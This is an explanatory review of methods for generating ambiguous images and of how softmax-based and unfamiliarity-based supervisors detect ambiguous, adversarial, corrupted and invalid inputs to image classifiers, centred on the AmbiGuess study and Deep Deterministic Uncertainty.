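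Tools that corrupt or attack images don't help create ambiguous ones, since they are meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Tools that search for images near a classifier's decision boundary don't help either, since those images aren't necessarily ambiguous.

Weiss and colleagues therefore set four goals for AmbiGuess. Each image should come with a probability for each class, the images should be diverse, and the method shouldn't depend on the classifier under test. Most importantly for a comparison of supervisors, the method shouldn't use any supervisor's score to create or select images, because that could give some supervisors an unfair advantage.

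### How AmbiGuess works

AmbiGuess uses autoencoders that compress each image into two numbers, so every image corresponds to a point on a plane called the latent space. The decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs images from these points, can also turn a point that matches no training image into a new image. A point halfway between the 1s and the 4s might produce a digit that could be either.

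With an ordinary autoencoder trained on all ten digits, this often fails because other digits lie between the two classes. In one example, the straight line from the 0s to the 7s runs through the 4s, so an image from the middle of the line would simply be a 4. AmbiGuess avoids this by training a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, which means 45 autoencoders for ten classes. A thousand classes would make almost 500,000 pairs, but developers would only need autoencoders for the pairs that can realistically be confused.

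The two classes also need to be far enough apart to leave a gap. AmbiGuess therefore uses a regularized adversarial autoencoder, which lets the developer decide where each class should lie. For instance, the 1s could form a round cloud centred on (−3, 0) and the 4s another centred on (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. An additional network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the points of real images from points drawn at random from these two clouds. Each round of training has three steps:

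1. The encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct the training images more accurately.
2. The discriminator learns to tell encoded images from random points in the clouds.
3. The encoder learns to place images where the discriminator can't tell the difference.

If training succeeds, the 1s and 4s fill their assigned clouds and few images lie near (0, 0). Points in that gap are likely to produce ambiguous digits.

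The discriminator also provides the labels. For any point, it outputs a value for each of the two classes that approximates how densely the class's cloud covers the point. Dividing both values by their sum turns them into probabilities. If the values are 0.3 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 4, the image gets a label of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 4. (This assumes that the two classes are equally common.)

Picking points evenly from the gap would produce many near-duplicates, because in some areas a large step barely changes the image. AmbiGuess instead chooses points as follows:

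1. It limits the search to a rectangle between the centres of the two clouds and divides it into a grid.
2. It computes the label at the centre of each cell. If the two probabilities differ by more than a set limit, it ignores the cell.
3. It weights each remaining cell by the size of the decoder's gradient at its centre, which measures how quickly the image changes as the point moves. A cell with a gradient of 6 is three times as likely to be chosen as one with a gradient of 2.
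4. It draws a cell according to these weights, picks a random point inside it and decodes the point into an image.
5. It labels the new image and discards it if its two probabilities differ by more than the limit.

The last check is necessary because a point near the edge of a cell can be less ambiguous than the centre.

Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes to get more varied images. They kept an autoencoder only if its discriminator was close to guessing (40% to 60% accuracy) when telling encoded images from random points, and assigned more than 90% of clear images to the right class. They generated 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for each of the two tasks.

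The difference could be at most 0.4 for training images and 0.25 for test images, so the most lopsided label allowed in the test set is 0.625 to 0.375. The test set therefore can't be used to check whether supervisors detect milder ambiguity.

The exact probabilities deserve some caution too, because they depend on where the developer places the clouds. With the clouds in the example above, a perfect discriminator would give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 at (0, 0) and about 0.65 and 0.35 at (0.1, 0), even if the two images looked the same to a person.

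### Checking the images with classifiers

To check the images, Weiss and colleagues trained four types of network on a mixture of nominal and ambiguous images and measured how they classified the ambiguous test images. They used four measures:

- Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. It should be low for ambiguous images, since even a good network can do little better than guess between two almost equally likely classes.
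- Top-2 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is one of the network's two most probable classes.
- Top-pair accuracy is the share for which the network's two most probable classes are exactly the two in the image's label, in either order.
- Softmax entropy shows how widely the network spreads its probability.

Suppose an image is labeled as a 3 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. If a network gives 0.45 to the 8, 0.25 to the 3 and less to every other digit, its top prediction is the less likely class, but its top two predictions are still the correct two digits.

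The table shows the results for digits, averaged over the four types of network. It includes AmbiguousMNIST, an earlier dataset discussed below.

| Test images | Training images | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess | nominal and ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess | nominal only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| AmbiguousMNIST | nominal and ambiguous | 0.72 | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
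| AmbiguousMNIST | nominal only | 0.65 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 |
| Nominal | nominal and ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.99 | – | 0.15 |

After mixed training, the networks behaved as they should if the images are ambiguous. They were right only about half the time but almost always identified the two intended digits. Their entropy was eight times as high on these images as on nominal ones.

The average entropy of 1.22 is a little above the ideal of 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between two classes. Some of the networks must therefore have given noticeable probability to other digits. (This assumes that the figures are in bits, as their size suggests.) The two most elaborate networks came closest to the ideal, with averages of 0.96 and 0.99.

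### Why the classifiers need ambiguous training images

The AmbiGuess images are out-of-distribution as well as ambiguous for a network trained only on clear digits, so a supervisor might raise an alarm for either reason. Weiss and colleagues added ambiguous images to the training set to make the ambiguous test images in-distribution, so that most of the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric.

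Without ambiguous training images, the networks identified the right pair only 32% of the time, and their entropy fell from 1.22 to 0.73 (second row of the table). They often gave a high probability to one digit, which in many cases was neither of the two intended ones. Mixed training lowered accuracy on nominal digits only slightly, from 97.4% to 97.0%.

The supervisor results in the next section all come from networks with mixed training, so they apply best to a system whose training data contains many ambiguous inputs. If a developer has removed ambiguous images from the training data, such inputs may be unfamiliar to the network, and softmax scores may detect them less well.

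With mixed training, a network could also learn to split its probability whenever an image looks slightly artificial, because all the ambiguous training images come from decoders while the nominal ones are scans of real handwriting. The top-pair results show that the networks recognise which two digits are involved, but the artificial look could still contribute to the high entropy. Measuring the entropy on clear digits generated by the same decoders would help test this.

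### AmbiguousMNIST and the problem of circularity

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) had already generated ambiguous digits to test their method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They used a variational autoencoder to blend the compressed versions of two digits and decode the result. They then drew the labels at random from the softmax probabilities of an ensemble of ordinary digit classifiers.

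Many blends were "junk" images, which the researchers removed using the ensemble's mutual information. They selected from the rest by softmax entropy, aiming for a wide range of entropy values within each class. The resulting dataset, AmbiguousMNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines it in equal parts with ordinary MNIST.

Weiss and colleagues object that this filtering is circular if the images are used to compare supervisors, because mutual information and softmax entropy are also supervisor scores. For example, if the filter removes images on which an ensemble disagrees, the remaining images will tend to have low mutual information. A test on them would then seem to confirm that mutual information does not detect ambiguity.

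As a precaution, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the classifiers that had selected the images and trained new ones, which also had high entropy on the ambiguous digits. This shows that the high entropy isn't peculiar to the original networks. But it doesn't remove the bias towards particular scores, since different networks are likely to have high entropy on many of the same images. The objection therefore holds for comparing supervisors, though it matters less for the dataset's original purpose.

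Weiss and colleagues also conclude from the figures in the table that their own images are more ambiguous. They add that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images in AmbiguousMNIST have labels with only one class. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because Mukhoti and colleagues wanted a wide range of ambiguity, while the AmbiGuess test set contains only near-even splits. The AmbiGuess test set should therefore have higher entropy and lower top-1 accuracy by design.

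### Do people find the images ambiguous?

All the checks so far rely on neural networks, but an ambiguous image is meant to be ambiguous to a perfect human reader too. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 randomly selected images for each task and judged only a few of the digits to be clear or invalid. One of these had a label split between 0 and 1, although most people would see a clear 0 with a barely visible line inside it.

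The fashion images are less convincing. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most classes, as no real object is halfway between a shoe and a bag. Most of the images they show are overlays of two items. The networks still identified the right pair 87% of the time after mixed training, but that shows only that both items are recognisable. Results on these images may not apply to natural ambiguity.

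Weiss and colleagues left a study with human participants to future work. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, later considered both datasets for such a study. They rejected the AmbiGuess digits because most looked like half of one digit's pixels combined with half of another's, rather than like ambiguous handwriting. They also found that some images appeared in both the training and the test set. A network could memorise those images, so the test set may resemble its training data more than new ambiguous digits would.

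Pavlovic and colleagues chose AmbiguousMNIST instead and asked people to relabel about 2,500 of its images. Each participant answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and each image received about six sets of answers. Participants gave different answers on 81% of the images, compared with 40% for a sample of ordinary MNIST digits. But the most popular digit differed from the dataset's label for about 33% of the AmbiguousMNIST images, compared with 3% for MNIST. The researchers deliberately included many difficult images in both samples.

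Most of these images are ambiguous to people, but the classifier-generated labels often don't match the digits people see. AmbiGuess also gets its labels from a network, and nobody has checked them in the same way. The missing check matters less when AmbiGuess is used to test supervisors, because AUC-ROC only requires that an image be ambiguous and doesn't use the exact probabilities.

### Measuring ambiguity by human disagreement

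Researchers can avoid artificial images by asking many people to label real ones. The best-known example, CIFAR-10H, covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. About 50 people labelled each image. If 30 say "deer" and 20 say "horse", the estimated label is 0.6 deer and 0.4 horse, obtained without using any classifier or supervisor.

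*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on only 36% of CIFAR-10H images. When they disagreed, they tended to choose between related classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. Eight networks trained on single labels all predicted the same class for 84% of the images. The correlation between human disagreement and the networks' uncertainty ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10H and a facial-expression dataset.

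The 64% of photographs without unanimous labels need not all be seriously ambiguous, because with about 50 annotators, a single careless click is enough to break unanimity. People may also disagree because they lack knowledge, which is human epistemic uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues equate true ambiguity with human ambiguity only in simple domains that people know perfectly. Digits nearly meet that condition, unlike medical images.

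The four causes of failure can also overlap, depending on what makes an image ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the ambiguous images in CIFAR-10H are typically ones whose low resolution leaves several classes plausible. If an image becomes so blurred that nobody can tell a deer from a horse, it is arguably both corrupted and ambiguous.

An image can also have several correct labels without being ambiguous. ImageNet-ReaL, a set of revised labels for the large photo collection ImageNet, allows more than one label per image. When an image has several, it is often because it shows several objects. A photo of a desk with a computer on it can have two correct labels even though there is no doubt about what it shows.

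Near-even splits seem to be rare in real data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes four datasets in which people labelled individual objects in photographs, with at least 11 votes per object. Two or more classes tied for first place in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure understates the ambiguity, because 11 votes can't split evenly between two classes. Still, strongly ambiguous images seem rare enough that a researcher who wants thousands of them would have to pay for a very large number of votes, which may be why generators are attractive.

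Some newer datasets combine generated images with human labels. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make digits that either left one classifier undecided or led two classifiers to different answers, then showed the digits to people. The resulting dataset, variMNIST, has 19,943 images with about six human answers each. Participants disagreed on more than half of the images.

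Classifiers guided the generation of variMNIST, so it has some of the same circularity as AmbiguousMNIST, but researchers can use the human answers to discard images that are difficult only for networks. An ordinary classifier's uncertainty can be a poor guide to human ambiguity, even when the network is able to learn that ambiguity. For one network, the correlation between its entropy and the entropy of the human answers was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on human answers.

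Text-to-image models can now generate ambiguous scenes that look like photographs. *HumblePRM* (2026) uses them to make images that could show something harmless or something dangerous, such as dietary supplements that might be illegal drugs. The prompts ask for a realistic scene whose nature can't be determined. The method alternates between three generators so that one generator's visual style doesn't become a clue that an image is ambiguous. The images are meant for vision-language models, but the same approach could supply more realistic tests for ordinary classifiers if people confirm that the images are ambiguous.

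## Which supervisors detected which inputs?

Weiss and colleagues tested their 16 supervisors on four test sets of digits and four of fashion items. They supervised four types of classifier: a simple convolutional network, a fully connected network, and two much deeper networks, DenseNet and ResNet-50. Because training depends on random starting weights, they trained each type five times and averaged the AUC-ROC over the 20 runs.

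In the full results, published in 2023, softmax scores were best at detecting ambiguous images. Unfamiliarity scores were usually best at detecting adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, but most did worse than chance on ambiguous ones.

The table gives the AUC-ROC of eight of the supervisors against nominal images, with one row for each test set.

| Test set | Softmax entropy | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information | Dissector | DSA | LSA | MDSA | Autoencoder |
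|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.79 | – | – | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Digits, corrupted | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Digits, invalid | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fashion, ambiguous | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
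| Fashion, adversarial | 0.61 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fashion, corrupted | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Fashion, invalid | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Softmax entropy detected ambiguous digits almost perfectly (0.97), but it was not far above chance on adversarial fashion images (0.61). MDSA did much better on the adversarial fashion images (0.86) than on the ambiguous digits (0.31).

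The other three single-prediction softmax scores (maximum softmax, PCS and DeepGini) were within 0.02 of softmax entropy on every test set. Two of the four Monte Carlo dropout scores, mean softmax and predictive entropy, were within 0.05 of softmax entropy, so the many extra predictions that dropout requires gave little benefit here.

### Ambiguous images

Softmax entropy tied for first on the ambiguous digits with two ensemble scores, mean softmax and predictive entropy. On the fashion images it tied for first with DeepGini, at 0.92. Dissector was close behind on both. An engineer who only cares about ambiguity could therefore use the kind of supervisor that needs the least computation without giving up any detection performance.

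LSA scored worst on both datasets, at 0.17 and 0.16. Scores this far below chance mean that LSA and MDSA rated the ambiguous images as more familiar than ordinary ones. The autoencoder scored slightly above chance, at 0.62 and 0.53.

Mutual information detected ambiguous digits, although in theory it should not respond to ambiguity and its AUC-ROC should be near 0.5. On the digits, it reached 0.84 with the ensemble and 0.87 with dropout. On the fashion images, it reached 0.57 with the ensemble, close to the theoretical value, but 0.73 with dropout.

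An earlier version of the paper, *A Forgotten Danger in DNN Supervision Testing* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022), left mutual information out of its results table on the grounds that it performed much like mean softmax. In the full results, however, the ensemble's mean softmax reached 0.90 on ambiguous fashion images, 0.33 higher than its mutual information.

### Adversarial images

The autoencoder scored highest on adversarial digits, at 0.95, just ahead of MDSA and DSA. This is surprising because it never uses the classifier, and attacks change the pixels only slightly. MNIST's plain black backgrounds may have helped by making even faint noise easier to detect. On adversarial fashion images, the autoencoder scored 0.80, below MDSA (0.86) and DSA (0.85).

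Seven softmax-based scores tied for last on the adversarial fashion images, at 0.61. On the digits, most of them reached 0.79, and the worst supervisor was dropout's variation ratio, at 0.69.

LSA is an exception to the rule that unfamiliarity scores are better at detecting attacks. It scored 0.78 on the digits, no better than softmax entropy, though it beat softmax entropy by 0.14 on the fashion images. Although Dissector checks the earlier layers, it only matched softmax entropy on the digits and beat it by 0.07 on the fashion images.

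These figures each pool four kinds of attack, so they don't show which attacks a supervisor missed. How well softmax scores detect an attack depends heavily on its strength. Weiss and colleagues point out that an attack which barely changes the prediction leaves the top probability low and is easy to detect, whereas a stronger one can push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) later observed this failure in tests on 14 models. Maximum softmax fell below chance on attacked images because the attack had raised the classifier's confidence. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which MDSA also uses, reached 0.88 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. However, the attacker did not try to evade the detector, and the paper calls detection under that condition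 weak evidence.

### Corrupted images

The differences between supervisors were smallest on corrupted images. DSA and MDSA were best on the digits, both at 0.87, and DSA was best on the fashion images, at 0.85. The variation ratio was worst on both datasets, at 0.65 and 0.66. Weiss and colleagues recommend DSA for corruption but suggest the much faster MDSA as a compromise, which scored at most 0.02 lower.

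LSA was again an exception. It scored 0.73 on corrupted digits, 0.05 below softmax entropy, and on the fashion images it scored only 0.02 above softmax entropy. Ensembles did better than the simple rule suggests. Their predictive entropy scored 0.05 higher than a single network's softmax entropy on both datasets, and on the digits their mutual information matched the autoencoder's score of 0.84.

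A similar division appeared in a vision system that helps aircraft land. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared monitors, including one that looks for out-of-distribution images and one that relies on the internal workings of the supervised model. On nominal images, the model-based monitor improved safety about as much as the others while rejecting far fewer images. It was less effective at catching corrupted images that caused errors, whereas the out-of-distribution monitor rejected corrupted images well.

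### Invalid images

The autoencoder's results on invalid images differed more between datasets than any other results in the study. After training on digits, it separated fashion items from digits almost perfectly (1.00), but after training on fashion items, with digits as the invalid images, it did no better than guessing (0.49) and was the worst of all 16 supervisors. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct complex images can also reconstruct simple ones.

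MDSA was the most dependable supervisor for invalid images, scoring 0.98 on the digit task and 0.95 on the fashion task. DSA matched it on the digit task but dropped to 0.90 on the fashion task. On the digit task, the variation ratio scored lowest, at 0.72, and LSA (0.77) was slightly below softmax entropy.

On the fashion task, the ensemble did worse than a single network. The ensemble scored 0.66 with predictive entropy and 0.70 with mutual information, while a single network scored 0.74 with softmax entropy. Mutual information scored 0.86 when used with dropout instead of the ensemble.

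On this test set, softmax entropy's AUC-ROC varied widely across training runs of the single networks, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for DenseNet and 0.07 for ResNet-50. The single networks did better than the ensemble on average, but by about one standard deviation, so some of them could easily have done worse.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that ensembles are fundamentally unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they get worse at separating them from familiar ones as the amount of familiar training data grows. This is a reason to expect ensembles to detect poorly, but it doesn't explain why an ensemble would do worse than a single network trained on the same data.

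There is better support for using mutual information rather than the ensemble's other scores to detect unfamiliar inputs. In Weiss and colleagues' results, mutual information beat predictive entropy by 0.04 on invalid images in both tasks. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information more informative for images from an unfamiliar dataset, while maximum softmax was better at predicting which familiar images the classifier would get wrong. In that study, a deep ensemble's mutual information was on average 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

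The advantage of unfamiliarity scores over output-based scores depends on the kind of image. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on natural photographs and medical images of tissue, using five networks. On the tissue images, scores based on the model's confidence performed worse than chance, tending to rank ordinary tissue as more unusual than outliers. Density-based scores, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, remained reliable.

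On the natural photographs, however, no detector fell below chance, and the confidence scores were among the best. Energy, which is computed from the classifier's raw scores before the softmax, was the strongest single detector for one set of outliers, reaching 0.977. The tissue results fit the pattern Weiss and colleagues found, but the photograph results show that unfamiliar inputs can sometimes be detected without an unfamiliarity score.

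### Could one supervisor cover all four causes?

None of the 16 supervisors did well on all four types of input. One way to compare them as all-rounders is by their lowest score. Among the supervisors with a complete set of tests, the highest of these lowest scores on the digits was 0.79, for dropout with mean softmax or predictive entropy. On the fashion images it was 0.68, for Dissector, which did not have the top score on any test set but had no very poor scores either.

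Two supervisors would cover the test sets much better than one. On each of the eight sets, either softmax entropy or MDSA was within 0.02 of the best result. A system that ran both might not match those results, because each supervisor would add its own false alarms. These findings still support Weiss and colleagues' conclusion that developers need several different supervisors to detect all four kinds of input.

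Other research has also found that no detection method performs best across benchmarks, and that the ranking depends strongly on the dataset. *TASTE* (2026), which covers corrupted images, adversarial images and images from other datasets, repeats this observation from 2021.

### How solid are the numbers?

Weiss and colleagues report that the findings were consistent across their four types of classifier, but readers can't confirm this from the published tables. The appendix has a separate table for each type, but all four print the same 122 averages, to two decimals, as the main table. Only the standard deviations differ.

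Four such different networks are very unlikely to have produced identical results. The fully connected network classified 91% of nominal digits correctly after mixed training, compared with 99% for the others, so its softmax scores should differ too. The most likely explanation is that the overall averages ended up in all four tables by mistake. In that case the main table may be correct, but readers can't tell whether MDSA's advantage, for example, holds for every type of network or comes mostly from two of them.

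The preprint has the same problem. Weiss and colleagues have archived their code and results in a 49.4-gigabyte replication package (2023), which should contain enough to calculate the missing averages.

The missing averages matter because a supervisor's performance can depend heavily on the network it supervises. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors of out-of-distribution inputs on 56 models trained in different ways. After excluding the hardest category of inputs, the researchers attributed about 33% of the variation in AUC-ROC to the pairing of model and detector, meaning that a detector that suited one model often didn't suit another. They attributed only about 7% to the category of input.

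Repeating the training rarely changed the results much. The standard deviations averaged 0.015, and 374 of the 488 were no larger than 0.02, though the largest was 0.124. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between supervisors are therefore best treated as ties, but the gap between softmax entropy and MDSA on ambiguous images is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

Both datasets contain small greyscale images in ten classes. Weiss and colleagues chose them because their simple features make it possible to separate the causes of failure cleanly, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to more complex data. They also warn that some supervisors might have done better with different settings. There are no adversarial results for ensembles, so the study doesn't show whether an attack designed for one network in an ensemble would fool the other 19.

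After mixed training, the networks misclassified about 12% of the nominal fashion images, compared with 3% of the nominal digits. A high softmax score for one of these misclassified images correctly warns of an error, but it counts as a false alarm in the AUC-ROC. This may partly explain why softmax scores did worse on the fashion task.

Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) uses a similar design, training Bayesian neural networks on both clear and ambiguous digits, but it tests them only on ambiguous digits and invalid fashion images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the BROAD benchmark, which includes adversarial images, computer-generated images and photographs with several labels. A photograph can have several labels without being ambiguous, so BROAD doesn't test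 the most distinctive finding, that the supervisors best at detecting unfamiliar inputs miss ambiguous ones.

A supervisor with a perfect AUC-ROC against nominal images may still be unable to tell one kind of non-nominal input from another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined several detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, on a classifier of small colour photographs. The detectors separated nominal images well from adversarial images, flipped images, butterflies and handwritten digits. But the scores for these four groups overlapped too heavily to reliably identify which group an image came from.

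## Why does each family of scores miss what the other catches?

Softmax scores and unfamiliarity scores fail on different inputs because they measure different things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reduces the difference to two questions: whether an input's features (its activations in a late layer of the network) are far from those of the training images, and whether the classifier is uncertain which label to assign. An ambiguous digit of a familiar kind has features close to those of the training images, but the classifier is uncertain about its label. A shoe that a digit classifier confidently labels as a 1 may well have features far from those of the training images.

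### Why ambiguous images can seem more familiar than clear ones

Weiss and colleagues trained their classifiers on ambiguous images as well as nominal ones. A new digit that looks like both a 1 and a 4 therefore produces activations much like those of ambiguous training digits, so it lies close to the training data. They take the low AUC-ROCs of the surprise scores as confirmation that these scores only detect unfamiliar inputs.

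That reasoning predicts an AUC-ROC of about 0.5, but LSA reached only 0.17 on ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues do not explain this result, so the following explanation is an inference.

The ambiguous images may be more alike than real handwritten digits. A decoder generates each one from two numbers, whereas people's digits vary in slant, thickness and many other ways. Similar images produce tightly packed activation traces, which have low LSA. Suppose a layer has one neuron, there are equally many ambiguous and nominal traces, and the two groups lie far apart. If the nominal traces have three times the standard deviation of the ambiguous ones, the density at the centre of the ambiguous group is three times that at the centre of the nominal group, so LSA is lower there by log 3, or about 1.1. With ten such neurons, all independent, the difference would be about 11.

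Pavlovic and colleagues found duplicates between the AmbiGuess training and test sets. These would have a similar effect, because LSA centers a bell curve on the trace of every training image.

MDSA stores only a mean and a covariance matrix for each class, so tight packing alone wouldn't lower it. But ambiguous training images also pull the class mean towards themselves and widen the covariance in their direction, which can lower MDSA. These images shrink DSA's denominator too, which raises DSA and may explain why it stayed much closer to chance than LSA on ambiguous digits.

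Researchers could test the explanation by generating clear digits with the same decoders. If those also got low surprise scores, the cause would be that the images were generated, not that they were ambiguous. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment with other generated digits, the feature densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, so density scores probably don't always get very low AUC-ROCs.

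### Why softmax probabilities can be high for unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until the correct labels of the training images get high probabilities. If those images are all digits, training doesn't take the classifier's output for a shoe into account. That output is a side effect of the network's design, its random starting weights and whichever features happened to help tell digits apart.

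*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler task, predicting a curve from points in a limited interval. Inside the interval, four methods gave similar uncertainty estimates that matched their errors well. Outside it, the estimates differed visibly and none was reliable, because they depended on each method's assumptions instead of the data.

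*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network can become more confident as inputs move farther from its training data. A ReLU network passes on positive activations and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear within each of many regions of input space. If someone keeps multiplying an input by larger numbers, the input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the raw class scores typically grow in proportion to the multiplier. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

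*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, because the extra class outweighs the original classes there.

But photographs have a limited range of brightness, so an unfamiliar photograph is not far away in this sense. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu therefore studied unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021). Softmax scores had AUC-ROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 in these tests, and methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

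Pearce and colleagues attribute this partial success to the network's later layers, which detect features that distinguish the known classes. Most unfamiliar images lack those features or contain them in odd combinations, so the final activations are weaker and the raw scores are closer together. If an ordinary image has raw scores of 4, 0 and 0, its top probability is 0.96. Halving the activations would halve the scores (ignoring constant terms) and reduce that probability to 0.79.

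The arrangement of the classes also helps. Training pushes them apart in roughly evenly spaced directions, which leaves a large region between them where confidence is low. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the final weights in worse arrangements, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99.5%, but the networks became much worse at detecting images of clothes.

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs can miss an unfamiliar image that happens to contain features of a class the classifier knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested such scores on 14 classifiers of everyday photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. They were no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures.

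Two networks trained on the same data can also give very different outputs for the same unfamiliar image. If they confidently disagree, their averaged prediction may be as evenly split as for an ambiguous digit, but the entropy of either network alone would be much lower for the unfamiliar image than for the ambiguous digit.

Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. An ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its mutual information and its members' mean softmax entropy. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy, the one with higher mutual information must have lower mean softmax entropy, so at least one member gives it a lower softmax entropy than it gives the other input.

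### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. This can happen because nothing in training makes a classifier keep information that doesn't help separate its classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs look quite different from cats to a person, but the network was not trained to tell them apart, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis distance score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUC-ROC of only 0.537.

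Weiss and colleagues suggest that feature collapse explains why softmax scores did badly on corrupted and invalid images, especially for the fashion classifiers. This can only be part of the explanation. If feature collapse gave an unfamiliar image exactly the same features as a familiar one, MDSA would also fail when it used those features. But on invalid fashion images, MDSA reached 0.95 and softmax entropy only 0.74, so the activations that MDSA used must still have differed between familiar and unfamiliar images.

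Such a difference may not affect the class probabilities. *CORE* (2026) points out that the final layer computes its raw scores from only part of the information in the features. For example, suppose the last feature layer has two neurons, and the final layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero for every class. Features of (3, 0) and (3, 10) then give identical probabilities. If the second neuron's activation was always near 0 for the training images, MDSA would be very high for (3, 10), but every softmax score would be the same as for (3, 0).

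Pearce and colleagues found that softmax scores failed more often because features overlapped than because confidence grows far from the training data. Networks pretrained on other images had less overlap, probably because they had learned features that the final task didn't require.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) to measure both kinds of uncertainty with a single network and a single prediction. DDU measures epistemic uncertainty by the density of the training features around an input's features, and aleatoric uncertainty by softmax entropy. The density is only useful if the features haven't collapsed, so DDU first changes how the network is trained.

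The aim is for distances between features to reflect distances between inputs. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ with features f(x₁) and f(x₂), there should be positive constants K and L such that

K · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a suitable measure of distance. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. The upper limit prevents tiny changes to an input from producing very different features.

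DDU combines residual connections with spectral normalization for this purpose. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). Spectral normalization limits how much the layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose two inputs are 10 apart and g multiplies distances by at most 0.5. The two values of g then differ by at most 5, so the layer's outputs are between 5 and 15 apart and can't coincide.

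This argument requires a factor below 1. On digits, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit to 3 because it worked best in validation, so the argument gives no guarantee there. The support for the method is mainly experimental.

After training, the developers run all the training images through the network and fit one Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the features of each class. For new features z, the density is

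q(z) = Σ π(c) · N(z; μ(c), S(c))

where π(c) is the share of training images in class c, and μ(c) and S(c) are the mean and covariance matrix of their features. This is closely related to MDSA, because the logarithm of a single Gaussian's density equals −½ MDSA² plus a constant for that class. DDU therefore combines close relatives of MDSA and softmax entropy, the two supervisors that together came within 0.02 of the best result on every test set in Weiss and colleagues' study.

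At runtime, the method checks density first:

1. If the density is below a threshold derived from the training data, the input counts as out-of-distribution and the class probabilities can't be trusted.
2. If the density is high and the softmax entropy is high, the input counts as ambiguous.
3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, the system accepts the prediction.

The order matters because aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for familiar kinds of input. If a digit classifier's output has high entropy for an image of a shoe, that is not evidence that the shoe could be a 1 or a 4.

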